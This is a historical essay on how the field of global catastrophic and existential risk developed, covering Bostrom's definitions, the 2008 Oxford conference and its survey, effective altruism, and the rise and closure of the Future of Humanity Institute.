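# How the field of global catastrophic risk was built since 2008: research groups, funders and communities

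## What the field studies and where it stood before 2008

Global catastrophic risk is the risk of an event that seriously damages human well-being across the world. The usual examples are nuclear war, pandemics, asteroid impacts, volcanic super-eruptions, extreme climate change, and the misuse or failure of powerful new technologies. Existential risk is a narrower category within it, covering human extinction and outcomes in which humanity survives but permanently loses most of its potential. People who work on these risks study how such events could happen, how likely they are and how to prevent them. Some scholars call the academic side of this work existential risk studies.

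The Spanish flu pandemic of 1918 killed more than ten million people worldwide, which makes it a global catastrophe by any ordinary standard. It was not an existential catastrophe, because societies recovered and humanity's long-run prospects stayed much the same.

### The definitions

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted risks on a grid by scope (how many people they threaten) and intensity (how badly they would harm each person). He left a third dimension, probability, off the grid.

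| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | A stolen car | A fatal car crash |
| Local | A recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

A risk belongs in the last cell if the bad outcome would wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A world dictatorship that froze human development for ever would meet the second condition even if it killed nobody. A Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years would not qualify, and neither would a world war with conventional weapons, because humanity could eventually recover from both. Bostrom added that an endurable risk may still be horrible.

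Six years later, in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Bostrom and the astrophysicist Milan Cirkovic gave the wider term a much looser definition: a risk that might do serious damage to human well-being on a global scale. By their account, an earthquake that kills 10,000 people or costs $10 billion falls short, while an influenza pandemic that kills 10 million or costs $10 trillion counts, even if it spares some region entirely. They deliberately left the cases between those figures vague. Some later authors set the threshold at the death of about a tenth of humanity, which today means some 800 million people, or eighty times the deaths in the 2008 pandemic example. On the usual estimates of their death tolls, neither the Spanish flu nor either world war would reach that threshold. Two authors who write about "global catastrophic risk" may therefore have quite different events in mind, so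 it is worth checking their definitions before comparing their numbers.

Both texts also count a danger as a risk if the best available knowledge cannot rule it out, even if it later proves impossible. Bostrom's example is the first atomic test, which some physicists had worried might ignite the atmosphere. It could not have, but people who did not yet know that had to weigh the risk. This definition includes threats that have never occurred and for which no statistics exist. Astronomers can estimate the frequency of asteroid impacts from craters, but Bostrom and Cirkovic conceded that nobody has a rigorous way to assign a probability to a serious terrorist attack with a biological weapon in the next ten years. Analysts fall back on analogy and judgement instead.

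Bostrom's 2002 definition remains the standard one, but it is contested. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Hilary Greaves surveys the alternatives, including definitions based on lost expected value (the value of each possible future, weighted by its probability) instead of lost potential. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, argues that Bostrom set the threshold needlessly high and so placed mass suffering that humanity survives in a lesser category.

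### Precursors, 1945 to 2003

Novelists imagined the end of the species long before scientists organised to prevent it. In Mary Shelley's *The Last Man* (1826), one man outlives everybody else after a worldwide plague. Organised work began with the atomic bomb. Scientists from the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built it, founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in Chicago in 1945 and published the first issue four months after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. According to *A Brief History of Existential Risk* (Beard and Bronson, 2023), the founders set out to educate the public because they believed that public pressure makes politicians responsible. A sister body, the Federation of Atomic Scientists, based itself in Washington to be near officials. Rachel Bronson ran the *Bulletin* when she co-wrote this account. The magazine's Doomsday Clock began in 1947 as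 a cover by the artist Martyl Langsdorf. It became a running gauge of danger in 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb and the editor moved the hands from seven minutes to midnight to three.

In 1955 Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and other prominent scientists issued a manifesto warning that a war with hydrogen bombs "might possibly put an end to the human race". Two years later Russell and the physicist Joseph Rotblat started the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs, which kept a channel open between the two sides of the Cold War. Beard and Bronson credit Pugwash with vital groundwork for the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. It is hard to know how much of that would have happened anyway, but Rotblat and the conferences shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

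The Club of Rome, an association of scientists, economists and officials, approached the problem through the environment. Its report *The Limits to Growth* (1972) used early models of the whole world system to track population, industry, pollution, food and resources together. It concluded that growth would reach its limits within a hundred years if the trends continued unchanged. In such a model, the decline results from the trends acting on one another rather than from a single disaster.

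Research on nuclear winter, by contrast, traced a simple chain from one cause to one effect. In 1980 Luis and Walter Alvarez had proposed that an asteroid killed the dinosaurs by throwing up dust that blocked the sunlight. In 1983 the astronomer Carl Sagan and four colleagues published a model in the journal *Science* of a similar process after a nuclear war, in which soot from burning cities rises into the stratosphere and blocks the sun, and harvests fail around the world. Sagan had already made the argument in the popular magazine *Parade* to reach politicians and the public. The work also connected hazards that had seemed unrelated, since an asteroid, a super-eruption and a nuclear war could all starve people in much the same way.

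By then a few authors had begun to survey the dangers side by side, as Isaac Asimov did in *A Choice of Catastrophes* (1979). The philosopher John Leslie's *The End of the World* (1996) added the doomsday argument, in which each of us reasons as if drawn at random from all the humans who will ever live. Suppose that 100 billion people have lived so far. A random human has a one-in-two chance of being among them if the final total is 200 billion, but only a one-in-a-thousand chance if it is 100 trillion. Finding ourselves among the first 100 billion would therefore raise the odds of the smaller total over the larger one by a factor of 500, whatever those odds were to begin with. Bostrom thought the argument might be sound in theory but held that some of its conditions fail in our actual case.

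The astronomer Martin Rees reached a wider audience with *Our Final Century* (2003), in which he gave civilisation about a 50% chance of surviving the next hundred years. In *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a history of the field, Beard and Torres (2024) reasonably think that figure has little scientific value. But they grant that it drew scholars and the public to the subject.

### What was new in 2002

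Asimov and Leslie had each covered many threats in a single book before Bostrom did. Bostrom added a single category for these threats, defined by their outcome rather than their cause. An engineered virus and a badly programmed superintelligence (a machine far more intelligent than any human) have little in common as technical problems, but he grouped them because either could close off the whole human future and because the ordinary way of handling risk fails for both. People learned to manage floods, fires and epidemics by trial and error. After an existential disaster, nobody would be left to learn, or nobody would have the means to recover, so all the work has to be done beforehand. His rule of thumb for policy was therefore to maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential disaster.

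This is why Beard and Torres date the field to the 2002 paper. Most research at the time looked at a single risk, and the risk researcher Seth Baum observed in *Review of: Global Catastrophic Risks* (2009) that separate communities had traditionally studied each one. Specialists on nuclear war and on asteroids had no common venue and no shared way to ask which danger most deserved more researchers or funding.

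The paper did not come out of risk analysis, and it shows. Bostrom first presented it at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, a body concerned with nanotechnology. In May 2001 Bostrom announced a written version on the Extropians mailing list, a meeting place for transhumanists, who hold that people should use technology to go beyond their biological limits. The *Journal of Evolution and Technology* published it in March 2002, while he was at Yale. His four classes of existential disaster carry the mark of that audience:

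- Bangs: intelligent life from Earth dies out in a fairly sudden disaster.
- Crunches: humanity survives but never develops into "posthumanity", a condition beyond present human limits.
- Shrieks: some posthuman world arises, but a narrow and poor version of what was possible.
- Whimpers: a posthuman civilisation slowly loses nearly everything that people value.

Three of these four classes will seem odd to a reader who has no wish to become posthuman, and Beard and Torres argue that the link to transhumanism narrowed the field's appeal for years. Bostrom's rankings also look dated. As a basis for discussion, he listed the "bangs" roughly from most to least probable, starting with the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, followed by nuclear war, the shutdown of a computer simulation in which we might be living, and badly programmed superintelligence. He stated as his own opinion that it would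 be misguided to put the total probability of existential disaster below 25%.

The methods were mostly old. Researchers still studied threats one cause at a time, tracing the path from trigger to catastrophe and looking for a place to interrupt it, much as Sagan's generation had done.

### Effective altruism and longtermism

Effective altruism is a movement, organised from about 2009, that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. It starts from the philosopher Peter Singer's argument that a person who would save a child drowning in front of them has as much reason to help a stranger on another continent. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, who had decided to give away a large part of his income, co-founded Giving What We Can for others who wanted to do the same. Members compare causes by how important, tractable and neglected they are. Neglect is often the deciding factor, because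 an extra donation may do less good for a grave problem that already attracts billions. The movement began with global poverty and tropical disease and later added factory farming and the long-term future. Many members came to favour AI safety and engineered pandemics over climate change and nuclear security because others were already spending on the latter two. The movement's main contributions to the study of catastrophic risk were money and recruits.

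Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. Its proponents argue that future people matter as much as people alive now, and that there could be enormously many of them. Sagan estimated 500 trillion if humanity lasts another ten million years on Earth. Even a small change in the odds of survival then matters a great deal, since lowering the chance of extinction by one in a million would be worth 500 million lives in expectation. Some philosophers deny that possible future people give us duties now. Jan Narveson held that we should make people happy but need not care about creating more happy people. Others take the size of the result as a sign that the method is flawed, since a tiny chance of a vast benefit could then justify almost anything. People can care about extinction without accepting longtermism, because extinction would also kill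 everyone now alive. But longtermism explains why some donors ranked the subject above malaria, and why many researchers care so much about the difference between a catastrophe that kills most people and one that kills everyone.

### The work of building a field

Before 2008 hardly anyone earned a living from the subject. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, appears to date from 2000, although Beard and Torres give the year as 2005. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. In its early years it had three salaried researchers besides its director, and they spent much of their time on the ethics of human enhancement.

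Field-building is the deliberate work of turning a topic into a research field. In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, the institute's final report, Anders Sandberg (2024) lists the steps as convincing other practitioners that the topic deserves study, demonstrating that progress is possible, developing research agendas, establishing organisations and, if all goes well, helping to direct funding and interest to the field. Sandberg worked at the institute and says his account is neither unbiased nor complete. His list is a good guide to what had to happen, but not to when. The institute, for example, had its first donor, James Martin, before it had any results. The history below covers these tasks roughly in the order they became pressing, along with some that Sandberg omits, such as training newcomers and reaching governments.

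### Chronology

Sandberg and Beard and Torres supply most of the dates up to 2018.

- 2002: Bostrom publishes "Existential Risks".
- 2003: Martin Rees publishes *Our Final Century*.
- 2005: Bostrom founds the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford.
- 2006: The group blog Overcoming Bias starts; the forum LessWrong later grows out of it.
- 2008: *Global Catastrophic Risks* appears, and the Oxford institute holds a conference on the subject.
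- 2009: Toby Ord co-founds Giving What We Can.
- 2011: Seth Baum founds the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute.
- 2012: The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk begins at Cambridge.
- 2014: Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*; the Future of Life Institute begins work.
- 2015: The Future of Life Institute holds its conference on AI in Puerto Rico.
- 2018: Hilary Greaves establishes the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford.
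- 2020: Toby Ord publishes *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk for general readers.
- 2022: The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapses, and a large new source of grants disappears with it.
- 2024: The Future of Humanity Institute closes.
- 2025: Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder, renames itself Coefficient Giving.

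## Naming the subject and bringing researchers together, 2005 to 2011

Bostrom's 2002 paper put very different dangers into one category, but the people who studied them still had few opportunities to meet. In July 2008, an edited book and a conference brought them together. Both used the broader name "global catastrophic risks", which probably influenced who attended the conference.

### The book

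The plan for *Global Catastrophic Risks* dates from 2004, a year before Bostrom's institute opened at Oxford. Milan Cirkovic, who worked at the Astronomical Observatory of Belgrade, was then visiting Oxford on a college hospitality scheme. Bostrom and Cirkovic thanked John Leslie for interesting them in extreme risks many years earlier, and Bostrom thanked the donor James Martin. Oxford University Press published the book on 3 July 2008, with a foreword by Martin Rees.

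The editors recruited about 25 authors from fields that rarely appear in one volume. Near the start, the astrophysicist Fred Adams describes how the stars will burn out, the geneticist Christopher Wills considers how humans may evolve, and the bioethicist James Hughes writes about millennial movements, whose members expect the world to end or be transformed. Other authors came from insurance, economics, nuclear policy and climate science.

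After these background chapters, the editors sorted the hazards by origin into risks from nature, risks from unintended consequences and risks from hostile acts. The division is useful because the remedies differ. Astronomers can track an asteroid without its course changing in response, whereas a terrorist will look for a way round any defence. Preventing accidents requires caution from people who mean no harm. Some hazards fit more than one heading, since a virus can evolve in the wild, leak from a laboratory or come out of a weapons programme. The conference used the same three headings, and its organisers listed a talk on the misuse of biotechnology under "Nature", next to one on the influenza of 1918.

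On the conference website, Bostrom and Cirkovic explained why such different risks should be studied together. They argued that people make the same mistakes in judging different risks, and that some risks have similar effects. Much of the harm from a pandemic or a nuclear attack would come from the breakdown of social order afterwards, and asteroids, super-eruptions and nuclear war share the climate effects known from research on nuclear winter. They added that attention is scarce and prevention costs money, so somebody has to compare the risks to divide both sensibly.

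### Four days in Oxford

The Future of Humanity Institute held the conference at Oxford's Saïd Business School from 17 to 20 July 2008. The university's James Martin Institute co-sponsored it, according to *TEOTWAWKI!* (2008), the first of Reason magazine's dispatches from the event. Sir Crispin Tickell, a former diplomat, gave the opening lecture, and a wine reception for the book followed. *Some Pics from the Catastrophic Risk Conference at Oxford* (2008), a note from IEET, the institute Hughes directed, said the conference was meant to bring some of the book's authors together.

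The Future of Humanity Institute's (2008) programme lists 21 talks. The speakers included David Morrison, NASA's leading expert on asteroid threats, the virologist John Oxford, the CERN physicist Michelangelo Mangano, and Joseph Cirincione, whose foundation worked to reduce nuclear proliferation. Some of the audience worked in other fields. Wood (2008) wrote in *Rationally considering the end of the world* that he had taken a holiday from his job at Symbian, a smartphone software company, to attend.

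Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute gave the only talk devoted to artificial intelligence, a 50-minute slot on the Sunday morning, while astronomy and space had four talks. Reason's *The End of Humanity* (2008) reported that he argued a machine running a million times faster than a brain could do a year's thinking in 31 seconds and could improve itself by rewriting its own code. He said humanity would get only one chance to make it friendly. His main recommendation was to support mathematical research on the problem, which the reporter, Ronald Bailey, called "somewhat self-serving". Bailey disclosed that the Future of Humanity Institute had paid his travel costs.

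The organisers also invited people who doubted many such claims. In the Future of Humanity Institute's *Lecture Abstracts* (2008), Steve Rayner, who directed the James Martin Institute, compared modern predictions of catastrophe with medieval millenarianism and the cargo cults of Melanesia. The climate researcher Dave Frame said that claims of an existential risk from climate change lay well outside established science.

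A talk by Rafaela Hillerbrand, Toby Ord and Anders Sandberg dealt with a problem common to every hazard on the programme. An expert who calculates the probability of a disaster is really giving the probability on the assumption that the calculation is sound. The full estimate has two parts:

P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if the argument is flawed) × P(flawed)

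Suppose physicists calculate a one-in-a-billion chance that an experiment destroys the Earth, but their argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing a mistake. If the risk given a mistake is one in 10,000, the total risk is about one in 10 million, a hundred times the original figure. The speakers used the safety estimates for the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's new particle accelerator, as their test case.

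Accounts of the conference differed sharply in mood. New Scientist's *The end of the world is not nigh* (2008) said "we may never have been safer". Cirincione had said the threat of nuclear war was at its lowest for 15 years, and Morrison had ruled out an asteroid like the one that ended the Cretaceous period. Oxford thought governments were well prepared for an outbreak of H5N1 influenza. Sandberg's blog post *Yaaay! We're doomed!* (2008) listed the top existential concerns as biological weapons, nanotechnology weapons, superintelligence and disasters nobody had yet thought of.

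Both accounts can be accurate. Specialists who could count arsenals or track asteroids had evidence of progress. Bailey also reported that the nuclear speakers did not regard nuclear war or nuclear terrorism as a threat of extinction. The worst fears concerned technologies that did not yet exist, and nobody had comparable evidence about them either way.

On the Monday after the conference, Tickell chaired a workshop on what governments should do. *Record of the Workshop on Policy Foresight and Global Catastrophic Risks* (Tickell, 2008) lists 28 participants, including an official from the environment department and another, John Tesh, from the Cabinet Office. Tesh described a planning system that covered the next five years. A participant objected that some of the greatest risks might not arrive for 15 years or more but still required preparation now. The group made six recommendations to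 government, including more research on severe catastrophes 10 to 50 years away, tighter control of highly enriched uranium and an international process to assess biotechnology. None of the recommendations concerned AI, although Yudkowsky took part in the workshop.

### The survey

During the conference the organisers passed round an informal questionnaire. It asked for a best guess at the chance that each of eight kinds of disaster would happen before 2100, at three levels of severity. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, reported these medians:

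| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
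| All nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
| Extinction from any cause | n/a | n/a | 19% |

The ranking changes with the number of deaths. Of the eight risks, a natural pandemic ranks second for killing a million people but seventh for causing extinction. Superintelligent AI moves from seventh to joint first. Its median estimate is the same for a billion deaths as for extinction, which suggests that many respondents expected an AI disaster on that scale to kill everyone.

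Sandberg and Bostrom told readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". They had left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, so the medians may be too high. They also warned that people tend to give a higher total probability when a question breaks an event into named parts (unpacking bias), and that people overrate dangers that come easily to mind (the availability heuristic). The respondents were at a conference where speakers described a series of disasters.

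The survey had other weaknesses. The report did not state how many people had answered or what they worked on, and called them only "participants". A nuclear expert's guess about nanotechnology counted as much as anyone else's. People who choose to attend a four-day conference on global catastrophe may also be more worried about it than most. The questionnaire did not list climate change or asteroids, though the talks had covered both, so respondents had to write them in. Sandberg himself wrote in *Yaaay! We're doomed!*, four days after the conference, that asking people for likelihoods invites "cognitive biases, politics and mixing up probability with concern".

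Bostrom nevertheless cited the 19% figure in his 2013 paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. He described the survey as an informal poll of mainly academic experts, a stronger term than "participants", and cautioned that they might not represent expert opinion more widely. Later estimates were no firmer. BioEdge's *The end is nigh!* described a 2016 report, which the Oxford institute helped to produce, that put the risk of extinction at 0.1% a year and perhaps as high as 0.2%. Spread evenly over the years to 2100, the survey's 19% comes to about 0.23% a year. The numbers are close, but this adds little confidence because there is no record of past human extinctions to check either of them against.

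The survey is better evidence of what some of those present feared in 2008. For instance, they ranked nanotechnology weapons and AI joint first.

### Catastrophic or existential

Bostrom had called his 2002 paper "Existential Risks", but he and Cirkovic chose the wider term "global catastrophic risk" for the book and the conference. It let specialists take part without claiming that their subject could end humanity. William Potter, who studied nuclear proliferation, told the workshop that he found it implausible that terrorists would threaten human extinction by nuclear means in the near term. His contribution could have ended there if the discussion had been confined to existential risk, but under the broader term he went on to give five practical steps for keeping bombs and uranium out of terrorists' hands. An influenza expert or a climate scientist could likewise contribute without accepting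 Bostrom's views on humanity's long-run potential.

The editors' loose definition made it unclear which risks should take priority. It includes a severe influenza pandemic, for which health ministries already plan, so anyone who argues that the subject is neglected has to say which part of it they mean. Based on the survey, a funder who wanted to prevent a million deaths would start with wars and natural pandemics, while one who cared only about extinction would start with AI and nanotechnology.

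The word "existential" kept attention on that second question and gave people a reason to work on dangers that had few specialists of their own. But it also tied the subject more closely to Bostrom's philosophy, with its talk of posthuman futures, and left less room for experts on disasters that humanity would survive. "Existential risk" also makes literature searches harder. In *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025) found that authors use the term to mean many different things, and had to weed out unrelated papers, including some about illness. "Global catastrophic risk" caused them less trouble because hardly anyone outside the field uses it.

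Both terms remained in use. Seth Baum used "global catastrophic risk" in the name of the institute he founded in 2011, and the Cambridge centre founded in 2012 used "existential risk" in its name. Beard and Torres note that the field has also been called existential risk studies, existential risk research and existential risk mitigation. Jehn and colleagues avoided choosing between the terms by writing "GCR/ER" throughout. The wider term was better for bringing people together in 2008, because half the programme would have had little relevance to a meeting limited to extinction.

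### Reaching insurers

Insurers were a promising group to approach because they already employ people to price rare disasters. Peter Taylor, a research associate at the Oxford institute, was also a consultant to Lloyd's of London, the insurance market. He worked with the institute's programme on global catastrophic risk to start the Lighthill Risk Network. Sandberg describes its aim as bringing scientific expertise on risk from around the world to financial firms, insurers and reinsurers (companies that insure insurers).

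At the conference, Taylor described what the two sides could offer each other. Insurers use computer models to estimate losses from many extreme events that they once could not calculate. Those models are inadequate for new dangers such as biotechnology, which have no history of losses. Taylor told New Scientist that insurers could not estimate the frequency or size of such losses. Insurers therefore excluded these losses from cover, as they did those from nuclear, biological and chemical warfare.

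He proposed that governments underwrite extremely large but unlikely losses. Insurers could then cover the rest and adjust their premiums each year, which would give companies a financial reason to watch their own safety practices. The worst cases also threatened the insurance industry itself. According to Wood, Taylor said that the worldwide reinsurance business would have collapsed if a disaster on the scale of the New Orleans flood had come straight after the September 2001 attacks.

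The proposal would have been hard to make under the heading of extinction, since no one would survive to make an insurance claim. The wider label gave Taylor a problem that his colleagues at Lloyd's recognised from their own work. The network's achievements are less clear, because Sandberg records its purpose but no change in how insurers priced or handled these risks. It is therefore better evidence that the field could reach insurers than that it could change their practices.

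### What existed by 2011

In 2005 the subject had Bostrom's paper, Rees's popular book and a new institute in Oxford with a broader brief. By 2011 it also had a reference work from a major academic press, a second organisation in Baum's institute, and a name that specialists could use without embarrassment. Astronomers, nuclear analysts and AI researchers had met for four days. Researchers were also publishing, but very little. Jehn and colleagues count about ten documents from 2010 that used either label, some only in passing.

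The field still had no journal of its own, few salaried posts and no regular way to train newcomers. Most of the 2008 speakers went back to jobs in other disciplines, where colleagues would judge them on other work. The Oxford institute was already narrowing its focus, and its Winter Intelligence Conference in January 2011 was explicitly about AI.

Bostrom had complained to New Scientist that the biggest questions had been left to "speculation by journalists and retired physicists", and had said that bringing academics together would make it possible to compare the dangers and see which were most serious. The meeting did not produce that comparison either. The informal survey was its only numerical comparison of the risks.

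## Running a research institute inside a university: the Future of Humanity Institute

The institute that organised the 2008 conference began as a three-year project and lasted almost nineteen years, until Oxford closed it on 16 April 2024. Its history is well documented, but mostly from one side. Anders Sandberg, who worked there from January 2006 until it closed, wrote the final report. The main outside account, the journalist Tom Ough's magazine article *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, relies heavily on interviews with former staff. A chapter of his book *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (2025) tells the same story at greater length, so the two count as one source. Ough discloses that the magazine takes money from Open Philanthropy, the institute's largest donor, and Bostrom hosts the book chapter on his website. Oxford answered Ough's detailed questions with a short general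 statement, so most of what is known about the faculty's side of the dispute comes from what former staff concede.

### A three-year project

In 2005 the computing entrepreneur James Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million, by Ough's account the largest gift in the university's history at the time. A small part of it paid for Bostrom's institute, which was based in the Faculty of Philosophy and had four salaried researchers, including Bostrom. The institute said on its first website that it aimed to become "humanity's best effort at understanding and evaluating its own long-term prospects".

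Money was short, and the subject made it hard to raise more. Academic funders, as Sandberg notes, prefer research with prestige, a track record, a clear target and a home discipline, and the institute had none of these. The staff took on less relevant work to pay the bills. The European Union funded their first major project, ENHANCE, which ran from 2006 to 2008 and dealt with the ethics of human enhancement. The Oxford team covered ways of improving mental abilities, writing what the grant required and trying to protect some time for the questions they cared about. Philosophers from outside the institute sat on its appointment panels, so some recruits also needed a record the faculty would recognise.

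The small team published almost two journal papers a month between November 2005 and July 2007. In a report to its funders and supporters, the institute counted 40 journal papers, 43 articles and book chapters, and 5 books for that period, with another 32 papers in preparation. The figures do not separate the work it wanted to do from the work it did for money. Sandberg concedes that a fair amount may have been done for money, and that people worried about a lack of focus. He quotes an online reply in which someone from the institute's side blamed a lack of unrestricted funding (money an organisation can spend as it chooses). Their explanation was that staff without such funding had to chase academic grants, and that the less relevant papers that resulted might then put off private donors.

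### Working methods

Sandberg compares the institute to a greenhouse. The staff looked for an important, neglected topic and sheltered it while they checked whether anyone could make progress on it. If so, they published some results to prove it, set out directions for research, and drew other people in. Once the topic could survive elsewhere, they moved on to another.

Whole brain emulation, the idea of copying a human mind into a computer, went through the first of these steps. The institute held a workshop in 2007, and in 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom published a roadmap of the technology emulation would require. Another workshop followed in 2023. Sandberg says activity has grown steadily but the field is still small.

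The staff were also willing to drop a successful topic. By about 2010 they had published numerous papers and books on cognitive enhancement, and academic interest was still high. But they wound down most of this work because they expected it to matter less over the coming years than catastrophic risks and artificial intelligence. They also handed on their work for Amlin, a reinsurance company that had asked whether insurers who rely on the same few catastrophe models might all go wrong together. The institute produced a scoring system for that risk in 2015, and a collaboration with another Oxford institute later took over the research.

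Changing topics this often requires changing people. Sandberg writes that firing anyone at Oxford is "basically impossible", so the institute offered contracts of two or three years, which let it take a chance on candidates who might not work out. He estimates from memory, not personnel records, that "maybe about 30%" of them received an offer to extend, and we can't tell from this whether the institute kept the right people. Sandberg thinks the short contracts selected for people who loved the work over careerists. They presumably also put off some good candidates who needed a secure income.

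The institute had little formal management. Staff held very few planning meetings and met mostly to discuss ideas, often informally. They did not have to teach, and over time the pressure to publish in journals eased too. Bostrom told Ough that he thought of his researchers as jewels and wanted to build a setting around them with "the smallest possible number of distractions". Sandberg lists tolerance for eccentrics among the reasons for the institute's success, and Bostrom, its director, had unusual habits himself. He arrived in the afternoon and worked into the small hours. He kept a running score on a whiteboard of how the institute was doing, but never explained how he calculated it.

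### From four people to forty

The success of Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought in much more money, and much of the later funding came with few conditions. In 2018 Open Philanthropy granted £13.3 million, which Sandberg describes as the largest donation the philosophy faculty had received up to then. Researchers could now set up their own groups within the institute, with wide autonomy. One group worked on biological risks, and a new Research Scholars Programme brought in junior researchers for two years at a time. Just before the pandemic the institute reached its peak of around 40 staff, along with interns, summer fellows and visitors. A floor plan in the final report shows its offices at their fullest, in October 2019.

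By then, according to Ough, the institute was larger than the faculty that housed it, attracted more money and attention, and employed many more non-philosophers than philosophers. Niel Bowerman, its assistant director from 2015 to 2017, told him that the faculty's "currency" was well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while the institute's was "cool ideas that could improve the world".

That difference had existed from the start, but lack of money had hidden it. A group that depends on academic grants has to write papers that academics respect. Unrestricted money removed that obligation and, as intended, let the researchers work on what they thought most important. It also gave the faculty's philosophers less reason to see the results as their kind of work.

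### The dispute with the faculty

Hiring caused much of the friction. Bostrom wanted to recruit quickly and from any discipline. He was a party to the dispute, and he caricatured the faculty to Ough as a place that hires somebody to teach ancient philosophy and, when that person retires 40 years later, hires another. Sandberg's complaints are more specific. He says the institute found it nearly impossible to appoint senior people whose discipline belonged to another faculty, and that rules favouring conventional academic careers blocked some candidates from under-represented groups.

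Grants were slow to reach the institute even after they were approved. In one case, the funder and the university had both approved a small grant, but the institute's staff still had to read and write 308 emails before the money was in the faculty account and they could spend it. An administrator jokingly named this amount of effort "the Oxford". At five minutes an email, one Oxford is about 26 hours of work. Nobody has published a figure for an ordinary grant elsewhere in the university, so it is hard to say how unusual this was.

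A similar delay had a more serious result during the pandemic. Jan Kulveit, who led a project to forecast the spread of Covid-19, wanted to extend it to the whole world and warn governments of a possible second wave. He told Ough that a philanthropic funder had offered the money. The university would have found it too difficult to accept, partly because the project planned to hire outside software engineers, and the expansion never happened.

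The faculty had grievances of its own. The institute's staff used Gmail when they should have used Outlook, and travelled without filing risk assessments. They once forgot to cancel a SIM card bought for a visitor, and the faculty had to pay the monthly charges. These were small matters, but someone in the faculty office had to deal with each one. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an administrator at the institute before he became the first executive director of the Cambridge centre, wrote that the institute "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". His view deserves weight because he worked on this relationship and admired much of what the institute did.

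Several former staff told Ough that relations worsened after a new faculty chair took over in 2018. The chair declined to comment. One participant told Ough that in 2019 the staff drew up a shared list of things that might destroy the institute, and many suggested some version of "administrative headwinds", including a hiring freeze. The freeze still came as a shock when it began in late 2020, along with a ban on fundraising. The Future of Humanity Institute's closing statement attributes both measures to the faculty, while Ough's article attributes the hiring freeze to the university. The rules were occasionally relaxed after negotiation.

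Every former staff member Ough interviewed believed the measures were meant to throttle the institute, but they had no direct evidence of motive. Limited administrative capacity could also explain the measures. A large part of the £13.3 million grant remained unspent, which Sandberg blames on both the freezes and the faculty's "limited" administrative capacity for hiring. A small office that could not keep up with the institute's recruitment would have had a reason to stop it from growing, even without ill will.

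The short contracts made the freeze far more damaging than it would have been to a department of permanent staff. As an illustration, if 40 people hold three-year contracts with evenly spread end dates, about 13 contracts end each year. If the institute extends 30% of them, nine people leave. With hiring frozen, it can't replace them and loses nearly a quarter of its staff in the first year without dismissing anyone. The real institute could have extended more contracts than usual, but its headcount did fall quickly. By June 2022, according to Ough, it was back to its 2017 level. Sandberg most regrets losing the junior researchers.

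The institute had other problems too. It asked Open Philanthropy to press the vice-chancellor for more autonomy, and staff told Ough that Oxford reacted badly. The largest team left in 2021 to become the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. That August, Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had built the Research Scholars Programme, resigned in a letter to Bostrom that he also shared with colleagues and some allies. According to Ough, who has read the letter, Cotton-Barratt praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but wrote that Bostrom delegated badly, communicated too little with staff and put his own research ahead of relations with the university. Somebody passed the letter to the faculty. Bostrom thought it well-meant but said it "set us back administratively by about a year".

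Tanya Singh, who had held several senior operations posts and sometimes worked 22-hour days, left in June 2022. The faculty replaced her with a part-time administrator.

### The 1996 email

In January 2023, more than two years after the freeze began, Bostrom published an email he had sent to the Extropians mailing list in 1996, when he was 23. In a discussion of offensive ways of communicating, he had written that he liked blunt and repugnant statements if they were correct. His example was that black people are "more stupid" than white people, which he said he thought was true. He added that he did not dislike black people or think it right to treat them badly, and used a racial slur to show how he expected most readers to take the sentence. By his own account, he apologised within a day of sending the email.

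Émile Torres, a former longtermist turned critic of the movement who co-wrote the history of the field with Beard, had found the email. Bostrom learned that it was about to come out and released it first, with a new apology that Sandberg posted on Twitter for him. He wrote that he completely repudiated the "disgusting" email, and that unequal access to education, nutrition and health care was deeply unfair and led to unequal outcomes, sometimes including differences in cognitive ability. He said that whether genes contribute to differences between groups was outside his expertise.

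Torres and other critics treated Bostrom's email and apology as evidence that eugenic ideas underlie longtermism. Some of the institute's staff also disapproved of the apology, and one former member told Ough it was "insensitive". The university suspended Bostrom and investigated. In August 2023 it told him that it did not consider him a racist and considered his apology sincere, and he returned to work.

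The freeze began before the controversy over the email, so the email cannot explain it. In *FHI has shut down yesterday*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter said they had been consulted for a review of the institute's position before the controversy and wrote that relations with the faculty and the university were "already highly dysfunctional". A forum comment is weak evidence by itself, but the dates support it.

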